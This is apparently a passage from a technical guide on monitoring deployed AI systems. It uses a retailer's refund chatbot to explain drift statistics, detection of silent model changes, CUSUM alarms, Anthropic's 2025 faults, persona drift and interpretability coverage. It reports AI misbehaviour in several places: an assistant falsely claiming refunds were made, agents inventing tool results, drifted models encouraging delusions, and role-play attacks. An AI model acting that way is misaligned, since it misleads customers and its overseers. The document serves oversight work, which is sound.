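|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refunds | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
| Deliveries | 35% | 40% | 0.007 |
| Everything else | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |
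| PSI | | | 0.060 |

Most users of the index treat a value below 0.1 as little or no change. But refund requests have doubled, and if the assistant behaves as before, so has the number of false claims it makes about refunds. Now suppose delivery questions rise from 35% to 60% of conversations before Christmas, everything else falls from 60% to 35%, and refunds stay at 5%. The PSI is 0.27, which most users would call a large change, although the number of customers at risk of being given false information about refunds has not changed. The index applies the same formula to every topic, so the retailer should also track the share of refund requests on its own.

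The PSI cut-offs are conventions. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes 0.1 as a moderate difference and 0.2 as a severe one. Yurdakul's *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018) examines rules that put the upper limit at 0.25. Yurdakul points out that people use these limits without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. Those error rates depend on sample size. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) reports that fixed limits lead banks to rebuild their models too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

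If the retailer's staff compared the topics in two samples of only 100 conversations each, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.1 in roughly one comparison out of ten. With a million conversations a week, chance has almost no effect on the index, but a real doubling of refund requests still leaves it below the limit.

A two-sample test takes the sample size into account. It calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same population. For topic counts, the analyst can use the chi-squared test. If *A* and *B* are the numbers of conversations on a topic in two samples of equal size, the test statistic is

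χ² = Σ (*A* − *B*)² / (*A* + *B*).

With three topics, chance alone produces a value above 5.99 only 5% of the time, and analysts usually call such a result significant.

This test has the opposite weakness, because in a large sample almost any difference is statistically significant. Suppose refund requests rise from 5.0% of conversations to 5.1%, and the "everything else" category falls from 60.0% to 59.9%. In two samples of 10,000 conversations, χ² is 0.11, and the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is 95%. In two full weeks of a million conversations each, χ² is 10.7, and that probability falls to 0.5%. The change is trivial in both cases, with a PSI of about 0.00002.

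du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties and suggest measures of the size of a change, including one that is easy to explain to managers. The overlapping statistic is the share that two distributions have in common. For the sale it is 5% + 35% + 50% = 90%, so a tenth of the traffic has moved to another topic. This number still doesn't tell the retailer whether the move matters. Minitab's advice to adjust the thresholds according to how well they correspond to the model's performance is more useful than any universal limit, but it requires evidence that input drift and performance are related.

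### Whether input drift predicts worse performance

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, which eventually learn whether a prediction was right. Measuring performance directly requires those outcomes, so *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes it as better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring. Input drift would be a useful early warning if it reliably came before a loss of performance.

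Inputs can change without much effect on a model's performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system before and after the arrival of COVID-19. They measured a diagnostic model's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A two-sample test on the images and the model's outputs detected the pandemic after a delay, but the AUROC remained fairly stable.

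The model may have got worse even though its score was stable. An average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them, and in further experiments Kore and colleagues found larger changes for individual conditions than for the average. The diagnoses they treated as correct also came from software that read radiologists' reports, and they warn that drift can affect such labels too.

The detector's sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. It detected the change when the researchers added an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 to a sample, but for patients over 65 they had to add an extra 30%. When they added men, it detected no change in samples of 500 images, and in samples of 4,000 it detected the change only with an extra 40%. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

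A second Canadian study found a closer link between drift and performance. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to test a model that predicts death within two weeks. The shifts they detected were associated with lower performance, either overall or in some groups of patients. When one hospital changed how often it ordered BNP, a blood test, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system.

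However, Subasri and colleagues chose changes that they thought might be harmful, so their results don't show how often an ordinary drift alarm would be false. The detector also found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, another blood test, or over the pandemic as a whole, though it found a temporary shift in April 2020.

Some real drift is harmless. Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients will need hospital care. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring system caught a real change in one input. The paper says the change could have affected the predictions if that input had been more important to the model, which implies that it did not affect them.

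Performance can also fall while the population looks much the same. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months after release, during which nobody changed the models. The clearest decline was in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope well below 1 usually means the predictions are too extreme. For a system that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, the slope fell from 1.01 before release to 0.71 after the first six months, while the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.78.

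Changes in patient demographics contributed little to this decline. In the same system, the calibration slope had a standardised association of −0.05 with demographic change, which is compatible with no relationship, and −0.42 with missing inputs. The missing items were often recent vital signs or laboratory results that had not arrived when the model made its prediction. Counting blank fields could have given a warning before the outcomes were known, while tracking only age and sex would have missed the problem.

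Kopanitsa studied four anonymous systems in a single organisation and found only associations, so it is unclear whether supplying the missing data would have restored the models' accuracy. For the retailer, the closest equivalent to a blank field is a late or empty reply from the payment software. Agents tend to invent results when a tool fails without reporting an error, so the share of late or empty replies is probably a better early warning than the mix of topics.

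These studies concern risk scores and diagnoses, and a chat assistant may handle unfamiliar inputs differently. In all of them, the size of a shift was a poor guide to its effect. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, also states that a large shift can be benign or harmful, depending on where it falls relative to the model's decision boundary.

Input monitoring is useful even when the model copes well, because it can show that a sample no longer represents the traffic. Suppose the retailer's staff read 50 refund conversations and 950 others each week, and find false claims in 2% of the refund conversations and none of the others. They estimate an overall rate of 0.1%. During the sale, the same quotas would give the same estimate, although the true rate has doubled to 0.2% because refund conversations make up a larger share of the traffic. Kore and colleagues describe a similar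 error in a hospital that samples fixed numbers of men and women. The retailer can correct the error by weighting each group by its current share of the traffic.

### Detecting a silent change in the model

A company that rents a model over the internet cannot inspect it, and the supplier may change the model or the equipment it runs on without telling customers. The company can look for such changes by sending the same prompt repeatedly.

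*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to do this. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before choosing each token it assigns a probability to every possible one. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the reply. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the 5 to 20 log-probabilities that came with it.

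These log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because the supplier runs requests on different machines and processes each one with a varying number of others. The method therefore compares averages from two groups of replies. For each token, the analyst calculates the mean log-probability in each group and takes the absolute difference between the two means. The test statistic *S* is the average of these differences over all the tokens. If three tokens' means change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, *S* is 0.2.

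The researchers tested the method on 290 versions of five small models, altered in known ways. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a changed model above an unchanged one, was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. It could often detect a single step of additional training, but LoRA, a lighter form of retraining, was hard for every method to detect. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

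They then monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model as offered by one supplier) every hour for more than four months. They used a strict alarm rule because they could not confirm changes independently. Each hour they compared two adjacent windows of 24 replies. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations, calculated from 100 earlier values. The rule should prevent most false alarms from random fluctuation, but nobody knows how many real changes it missed.

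It identified 37 suspected changes. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, accounted for 34 of them, even though a supplier could easily keep serving the same files. That number is high partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models. The other three changes occurred at OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which accounted for only about a quarter of the monitoring time. The remaining suppliers still had a higher rate, at about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year against 0.3 for those three, but three changes are too few for a precise comparison.

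No supplier confirmed any of the 37 changes. When the researchers contacted suppliers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial. A model served by Chutes began to return different tokens with the same probabilities as before, which suggests an adjustment to how the software converts numbers into text.

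The method works only where suppliers return log-probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, did so. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement with a test that needs only the reply's text. The test uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probabilities. When its randomness setting is zero, a model should always choose the more probable token, but when two are this close, tiny numerical differences make it switch between them. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the model stops giving one of the two replies.

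To find such prompts, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one reply. They collect 50 replies to each of five prompts as a reference, and each later check takes three more replies per prompt. Three replies to one prompt are weak evidence, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will be the same a quarter of the time (2 × ½³) even when the model hasn't changed. The researchers therefore average over the five prompts, and in live monitoring they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

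| | Log-probability tracking | Tied-prompt test |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier must return | Log-probabilities | Text only |
| AUROC on altered models | 0.915 (five models) | 0.9 (nine models) |
| Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1's prices | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Live monitoring | 189 endpoints, over four months | 53 endpoints, 23 days |
| Endpoints with a suspected change | 29 | 8 |
| Changes matched to a supplier's announcement | 0 | 1 |

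The two studies altered different sets of models, so their AUROC scores are not strictly comparable. The one match came from Together AI, whose public changelog recorded that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different, larger one on 29 January. This is better confirmation than any in the earlier study, but the change was large and announced, so it does not show that the test can find subtle changes in live use.

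Both methods could miss a fault that affects only some requests. In 2025 infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a similar fault hit the retailer's supplier, only two or three of the 15 replies in one tied-prompt check would come from the faulty system, probably too few to trigger an alarm.

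The retailer should also send its test prompts both to the bare model and through the complete assistant, with its system prompt. If only the complete assistant's replies change, the cause is probably in the retailer's own software. Testing only the bare model would probably have missed the changes in three incidents in 2025, when users of xAI's Grok on the social network X received a version with an altered system prompt.

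### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

A change in a model's behavior can easily look like a decline. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and many readers concluded that the model had become worse.

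The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused behaviour with ability. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test tried to run the marks along with the code, so it could count correct code as a failure. They also pointed out that the original test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers had used only prime numbers. A model that switched from nearly always answering "yes" to nearly always answering "no" would appear to have lost the ability, even if it had been guessing both times.

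The study did show that a new version can break software that depends on the old format, which matters to a developer whatever the cause. But it was not a test for silent changes. Chauvin and colleagues note that the versions it compared were openly different and that its approach requires thousands of queries. Those models are now several generations old, but the error is still easy to make. If a new version of the refund assistant wrote "Refund: complete" instead of a full sentence, a grader might miss the claim, and the retailer would see an improvement in honesty that had not happened.

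### What to do after an alarm

An alarm about the inputs or the model justifies measuring the assistant's behaviour again, but not telling customers that the assistant has become less reliable or returning to an older model, because the change may be harmless or even an improvement. Kore and colleagues recommend using drift detection in this way, as a signal to collect new labels.

Suppose the test prompts indicate that the bare model has changed. The retailer's staff first check the supplier's announcements. They then run the new version on the same 5,000 stored refund conversations they used to test the old one, with the same simulated replies from the payment software, so that the inputs and tools cannot explain any difference. The old version made 100 false claims. If the new one makes 98, the staff have no reason to intervene, but if it makes 160, they should warn the supplier and consider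 switching models while they investigate.

They also need a fresh random sample of live conversations, because the stored ones may no longer resemble what customers ask. People should recheck the grader's error rates on this sample. Any probe trained on the old model's activations also needs a new test.

The retailer should measure behaviour regularly even if no alarm sounds. A new error code in the payment software, for instance, could increase false refund claims without affecting customers' messages or the bare model's replies to the test prompts. The retailer would detect the increase only by measuring the false claims directly, with a separate alarm threshold.

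## Detecting changes in behaviour and setting alarm thresholds

Suppose the retailer grades 20,000 random conversations every week. The number of false refund claims will vary by chance, so staff need a way to decide when a rise is large enough to act on. They need a baseline to compare each week with, an alarm rule and an agreed response. They should choose all three before the first alarm, because an alarm is easy to explain away once it has happened.

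### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is a period that represents normal behaviour. The retailer might use eight recent weeks in which the model, prompt, payment software and grader stayed the same and staff found no serious fault. The baseline should also show how much the count of false claims varies from week to week. If false claims occurred independently and at a constant rate, the standard deviation would be about the square root of the average, or 4.5 for an average of 20. Real counts often vary more, because one payment outage can cause many false claims at once. OpenAI's misbehaviour rates also varied considerably over a single model's lifetime. If the standard deviation over the baseline weeks is 8, staff should use that instead of 4.5.

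The baseline can be fixed or rolling. Chauvin and colleagues used a rolling one, comparing each model endpoint with its own recent history so that erratic endpoints did not raise constant alarms. But a rolling baseline can hide gradual worsening. If the rate of false claims rises by 2% a week, each week is only about 9% above the average of the previous eight, yet after a year the rate is 2.8 times its starting level. A fixed baseline would reveal this rise, but it goes out of date. Xie notes that fixed baselines may not suit agents that learn, or agents whose users adapt to them. The retailer can use both, and replace the fixed baseline only after staff have checked that the assistant's current behaviour is acceptable.

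### What one week can show

A common rule raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. If staff verify every flag and miss no cases, they find an average of 20 false claims a week, and the alarm sounds at 34. Chance alone would produce a count that high about once in seven years. If the average doubles to 40, the alarm sounds in about 85% of weeks.

The unverified grader gives a much weaker signal. With 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, it flags 18 of the 20 false claims and about 100 harmless conversations, 118 in total. When false claims double to 40, it flags 36 of them and the same 100 harmless conversations, 136 in total.

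| | Ordinary week | After a doubling | Rise in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm in one week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verified cases | 20 | 40 | 4.5 | 85% |
| Unverified flags | 118 | 136 | 1.6 | 10% |

Verification helps detect the rise, and staff need to read only about 200 conversations a week to do it (the 118 flagged ones and about 80 others in which a refund attempt failed). Correcting the estimate for the grader's known errors would not help, because the correction magnifies the random variation as much as the rise.

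### Adding up the evidence over several weeks

A rise that is too small to see in one week may become clear over several. Change-point detection is used to find when a series of measurements stops following its old pattern. In Xie's formulation, scores follow one distribution until an unknown time and a different one afterwards. The monitor calculates a statistic from the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time the statistic exceeds a limit. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

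The best-known method is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. For rises in a weekly count, the rule is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*), where *z*ₜ = (*x*ₜ − μ)/σ.

Here *x*ₜ is the count in week *t*, and μ and σ are the baseline mean and standard deviation. The allowance *k* stops small chance variations from adding up. The sum *S* cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks does not delay the detection of a later fault. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

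*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, recommends setting *k* to half the shift that the user wants to detect quickly, measured in standard deviations. The chapter uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. The next table applies these values to eight weeks of unverified flags, with μ = 118 and σ = 10.9. The rate of false claims doubles at the start of week 4.

| Week | Flags | *z* | *S* |
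|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 112 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 125 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 115 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 139 | 1.93 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 131 | 1.19 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 144 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.92 | 4.43 |
| 8 | 141 | 2.11 | 6.04 |

None of these weeks reaches the 151 flags needed for a three-standard-deviation alarm, but the cumulative sum passes 5 in week 8, the fifth week after the change. The sum last rose from zero in week 4, which gives staff a likely date for the change. The chapter's formula for estimating the new level is μ + σ*k* + σ*S*/*N*, where *N* is the number of weeks since the sum was last zero. Here it gives about 137 flags a week.

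The chapter compares the two rules by their average time to an alarm. A longer time is better when nothing has changed, because every alarm is then false, but a shorter time is better after a real change.

| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Single-point rule | CUSUM |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 370 periods | 465 periods |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

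CUSUM detects small changes much faster than the single-point rule and very large ones slightly more slowly, so engineers often run both, according to the chapter. CUSUM would help the retailer even with verified counts, because the single-point rule would take most of a year to detect a rise of one standard deviation, from 20 cases to about 24 or 25.

These figures assume independent, normally distributed measurements and a baseline known exactly. They also cover both rises and falls. If the retailer watches only for rises, CUSUM should give a false alarm about once in 900 weeks. But a baseline averaged over eight weeks could easily be four flags too low by chance, which would raise the false alarm rate to about one every 70 weeks. A longer baseline reduces this problem.

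A doubling adds 1,000 false claims a week across the retailer's full traffic, so a five-week delay means 5,000 more. If staff and software repair half of them, as before, 2,500 customers are left without their money. With verified counts, the retailer would usually discover the problem after one week.

Any detector can react faster if it is allowed more false alarms, so detectors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) does this for detectors that read a reply as the model writes it. A trained version of CUSUM raised the alarm 11 to 13 tokens after the model began to make something up, compared with 31 for a simpler detector that scored each token separately. The CUSUM figure covers only the fabrications it caught, so a detector could have a short delay and still miss many fabrications.

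### Many indicators and repeated tests

A company that tracks many indicators will see false alarms even if nothing changes. Suppose the retailer tests 20 independent indicators every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64,

or 64%. Staff who investigate a false alarm in most weeks will soon stop taking alarms seriously. Even a single indicator has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over a year of weekly tests at this level.

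One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% chance of a false alarm equally among the 20 indicators. Each indicator then has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a week falls to just under 5%. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. With unverified flags, the chance of detecting a doubling in one week falls from about 50% to 14%. With the verified count, the chance would still be about 80%, which is another reason to verify the flags.

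The retailer can also keep the 5% threshold and grade a second random sample from the same week whenever an alarm sounds. If both samples must exceed the threshold, chance alone will produce a confirmed alarm for a given indicator in 0.25% of weeks. This adds little grading work because most indicators need no second sample in most weeks. The second sample does not protect against errors that affect both samples, such as a change in the grader. The retailer should also limit formal alarms to the few indicators that staff would act on and review the others monthly.

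Analysts often check the data more times than they planned, for example when a manager asks for a midweek update. Ordinary tests assume a fixed schedule, so extra checks raise the false-alarm rate. Xie recommends "anytime-valid" methods, whose error guarantees hold however often the analyst checks.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's replies had become worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The investigation found three separate faults, which Anthropic describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

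| Fault | Effect | Began | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Fix released from 4 September |
| Wrong server configuration | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code | 25 August | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Late August | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and later for other models |

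The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of these requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had much worse service than average.

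Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also made spot checks and released changes to small groups of users first. The evaluations missed the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

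A benchmark could miss a routing fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, but only 40% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the expected score falls by 0.3 percentage points, much less than the score's standard deviation of 1.3 points. If 16% go there, the expected score falls by 6.4 points, which would be obvious, provided the benchmark questions pass through the same routing system as users' requests.

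Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and had developed tests that better distinguish working from broken software. It also added a check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints. The postmortem gives the share of requests affected but not how much worse the replies were, so readers cannot work out which alarm threshold would have caught the fault.

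Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in 2026 to three changes in the product rather than in the model. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and later that month a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep replies short. Internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and the instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic then withdrew the instruction and now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

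User complaints gave early warning in both cases, though they are a poor estimate of how often a problem occurs. The retailer could therefore apply CUSUM to complaints about missing refunds, as long as it treats an alarm as a reason to grade more conversations, not as a measurement of the rate.

### Drift within long conversations

A model's behaviour can also change within a single conversation. Persona drift is a gradual move away from the character that a developer or prompt gave the model, and value drift is a change in the values its answers express. A weekly average can hide both. If false claims occur mainly after the twentieth message, and few conversations last that long, the overall rate will stay low.

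One way to measure drift is to ask the model the same questions at different points and compare the answers. *SPASM* (2026) asks about a simulated person's concerns, emotions and motivation before and during a conversation. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and measures drift as the cosine distance between the new embedding and the original. The distance is zero if the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. The distance shows that an answer has changed, but not whether it has become worse.

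Experiments that measure drift from outputs have found different amounts of it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant persona drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers used the first turn to tell models to express more or less benevolence, then asked 100 questions without repeating the instruction. The effect gradually faded towards neutral. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that models expressed values strongly in their first reply and then moved towards the simulated user's values.

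*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found much less drift in personas that models simulated across repeated conversations. The highest rate was 6.4% of personas, for the small model Gemma-4-E4B. But the study used each persona's first two conversations as the baseline, so a persona that had already departed from its assigned values by then would not count as drifting. The experiments also used different definitions and tasks, so their results do not support a single estimate of how common drift is.

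Drift can also be measured from a model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open-weight models as they played 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. They subtracted the average for these characters from the average for each model's normal assistant behaviour, which gave a direction in activation space that they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its normal one.

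The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near their normal position when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message predicted the model's position well (it explained 53% to 77% of the variation), but poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Much of this "drift" may therefore be a response to the user's latest message rather than a fault that builds up as the conversation gets longer.

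Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether the shift went with harmful replies. The first message gave the model a character, and the second contained a harmful question. The further the model's first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often its second reply was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Harmful answers were very rare at the assistant end. Away from it, their frequency depended a lot on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

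Preventing the activations from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without reducing the models' overall benchmark performance. This suggests that the axis influences behaviour, although the researchers chose the best of several settings using the same kinds of test. In individual long conversations, they saw models encourage delusions and suicidal thoughts after drifting. These examples are worrying, but they do not show how often this happens. The main correlation comes from assigned characters rather than gradual drift, the users were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier model. A shift along the axis is therefore a reason to check a conversation, but it is not evidence that harm has occurred.

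The refund assistant mostly handles practical requests, which kept the models in this study close to their normal behaviour, so it is more likely to lose track of an order than to drift. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older models in 100-turn conversations that required them to track budgets, stock or similar records. Their accuracy fell from roughly 60% at the start to about 10% after 20 turns, even when the questions did not become harder. When each question came with a correct summary of the current records, accuracy after 20 turns was between 65% and 71%.

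Measures of reply quality gave little warning of the drop in accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, while the textual similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between the repeated answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had collapsed. Logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. The decline also began in the first turn, so the conversations had no earlier period to use as a baseline.

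Şenol also calculated how small a drop a monitor can detect within one conversation. If the monitor averages the last *W* answers from each of *m* conversations, the drop δ must satisfy

δ ≥ (*z*₁₋α σ₀ + *z*β σ₁) / √(*mW*),

where α is the chance of a false alarm, β is the chance of detecting the drop, σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's score before and after it, and the *z* values come from the normal distribution. With accuracy of 0.8, 20 answers, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable drop is 0.24 for one conversation. With 18 conversations it is 0.05. If the monitor tests 67 times and divides the 5% among the tests, these figures rise to 0.38 and 0.09.

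The retailer should therefore pool conversations and compare false-claim rates at different stages, such as the first five turns, turns 6 to 20 and later turns. It can also send the assistant the current order and refund records with each message, so the assistant does not have to reconstruct them from a long chat. A stronger model may lose track less easily. Şenol considered one that was too accurate for the test's difficulty levels, so the size of the collapse may not apply to current models.

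### Responding to an alarm

If the cumulative sum passes 5 in week 8, as in the table, the retailer's staff first grade the conversations again and read the flagged ones, because a faulty grader could have caused the alarm. If specificity falls from 99.5% to 99.4%, the grader flags about 20 more harmless conversations a week, slightly more than the 18 extra flags produced by a real doubling of the false-claim rate. Among the 141 flagged conversations in week 8, staff should find about 36 false claims if the rate has doubled and about 18 if it has not.

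If the rise is real, staff first check whether refund requests have increased, since a busy week brings more false claims even if the assistant behaves as before. They then group the cases by channel, language, payment provider, model version and point in the conversation. Suppose requests have not increased, and one payment provider accounts for 22 of 40 cases when it normally accounts for 2 of 20. The other providers still account for 18, so the fault is probably in the connection to that one provider, and returning to an older model might not help. Checking dozens of segments is another form of repeated testing, so staff should confirm the pattern on a fresh sample.

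If the cause is still unclear, staff compare the current version with the old one on the same stored conversations. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) adapts McNemar's test for such comparisons, and in its experiments the method detected accuracy drops as small as 0.3%. The test uses only the cases on which the versions differ. Suppose the old version makes false claims in 100 of 5,000 refund conversations and the new one does so in 120. Both fail in 90 of the same conversations, so only the old version fails in 10 and only the new one fails in 30. If neither version were worse, these 40 cases should split about evenly, but the 10 to 30 split is 3.2 standard deviations from even. If staff treated the results as two separate samples, the difference between the versions would be only 1.3 standard deviations.

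An unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt, so staff should run the old version twice to see how often its replies differ. They also need to keep the old prompts and software, and to ask the supplier how long the old model will remain available.

The last step is to roll back the change. Staff should do this at once if customers are losing money and the change is easy to reverse, even if they have not found the cause. Anthropic withdrew its faulty token-selection software from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model. If a rollback is impossible or would bring back an older fault, staff can use other responses on Xie's list, such as human review or suspending a single feature. The retailer could stop the assistant from confirming refunds and have the payment software send the confirmation instead.

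After a rollback, staff search the payment records for customers who are still owed money and check whether false claims return to about 20 a week. They can restart the cumulative sum at 2.5, half its limit, instead of at zero, so that it signals sooner if the repair has failed. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this cuts the average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 periods to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 periods to 430.

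## Measuring how much of a model the interpretability tools cover

After an alarm, staff can compare model versions and read transcripts, but neither shows what the model computed before it replied. To see that, they need interpretability tools such as probes, which work on the model's activations. Interpretability coverage is the share of a chosen quantity, such as traffic or harmful events, that these tools reach, and the operator has to state which quantity it is using. The retailer's tools could run on 95% of its traffic and still miss five-sixths of the harmful events.

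Suppose the retailer now runs an open-weight model on its own servers, so that its staff can read the activations.

### Five denominators

| Share of what | Example | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed systems that have a tool | 1 of the retailer's 4 AI systems, or 25% | Whether anyone runs the tool |
| Traffic on which a tool runs | 950,000 of 1 million conversations, or 95% | What the tool can detect |
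| Activation variance that a tool reconstructs | 73% | Whether people understand the reconstructed part |
| Computation that a tool traces | 62% of the influence on the model's next word | Steps that the tool does not represent |
| Failure types that a tool can reveal | 3 of 12, or 25% | How common each type is, and how often the tool catches it |

The figures for variance and computation come from a recent research tool for the model Qwen3-8B, and the others are invented. A company that claimed "95% interpretability coverage" could mean any of the five.

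To see how the denominators combine, suppose that 12 kinds of harmful event each occur 1,000 times a week in the retailer's conversations. The retailer has probes for three of them and runs these probes on 95% of traffic, where they catch 70% of the cases they are meant to detect. If harmful events are equally common in the other 5% of traffic, the share that the probes catch is

0.95 × 3/12 × 0.70 = 0.166,

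or about 17%. That is 1,995 of 12,000 events. The next table shows how much each possible improvement would add.

| Change | Events caught per week | Share of all harmful events |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1,995 | 16.6% |
| Run the probes on all traffic | 2,100 | 17.5% |
| Catch 90% of cases instead of 70% | 2,565 | 21.4% |
| Add an equally good probe for a fourth harm | 2,660 | 22.2% |

A manager who tracked only traffic coverage would choose the least useful improvement.

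Real harms differ in frequency, so the share of harmful events caught is the sum of *f* × *t* × *s* over all the harms, where *f* is a harm's share of all harmful events, *t* is the share of its cases that occur in monitored traffic, and *s* is the probe's sensitivity. If the three monitored harms made up 60% of harmful events instead of 25%, the same probes would catch 40% of all harmful events.

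Coverage can also differ between groups of customers. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) studies hybrid models, which use simple readable rules for some cases and an opaque model for the rest. It defines interpretability coverage as the share of people whose cases fall under the rules, which is yet another denominator, and measures the largest gap between protected groups. The retailer could have a similar gap between channels. Suppose it runs its probes on all 900,000 written chats but only half of 100,000 phone conversations. Overall coverage is 95%, but phone coverage is only 50%. If phone conversations contain 40% of the harmful events, the probes run on 80% of all harmful events, and the share they catch falls from 17% to 14%.

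### Whether companies report coverage

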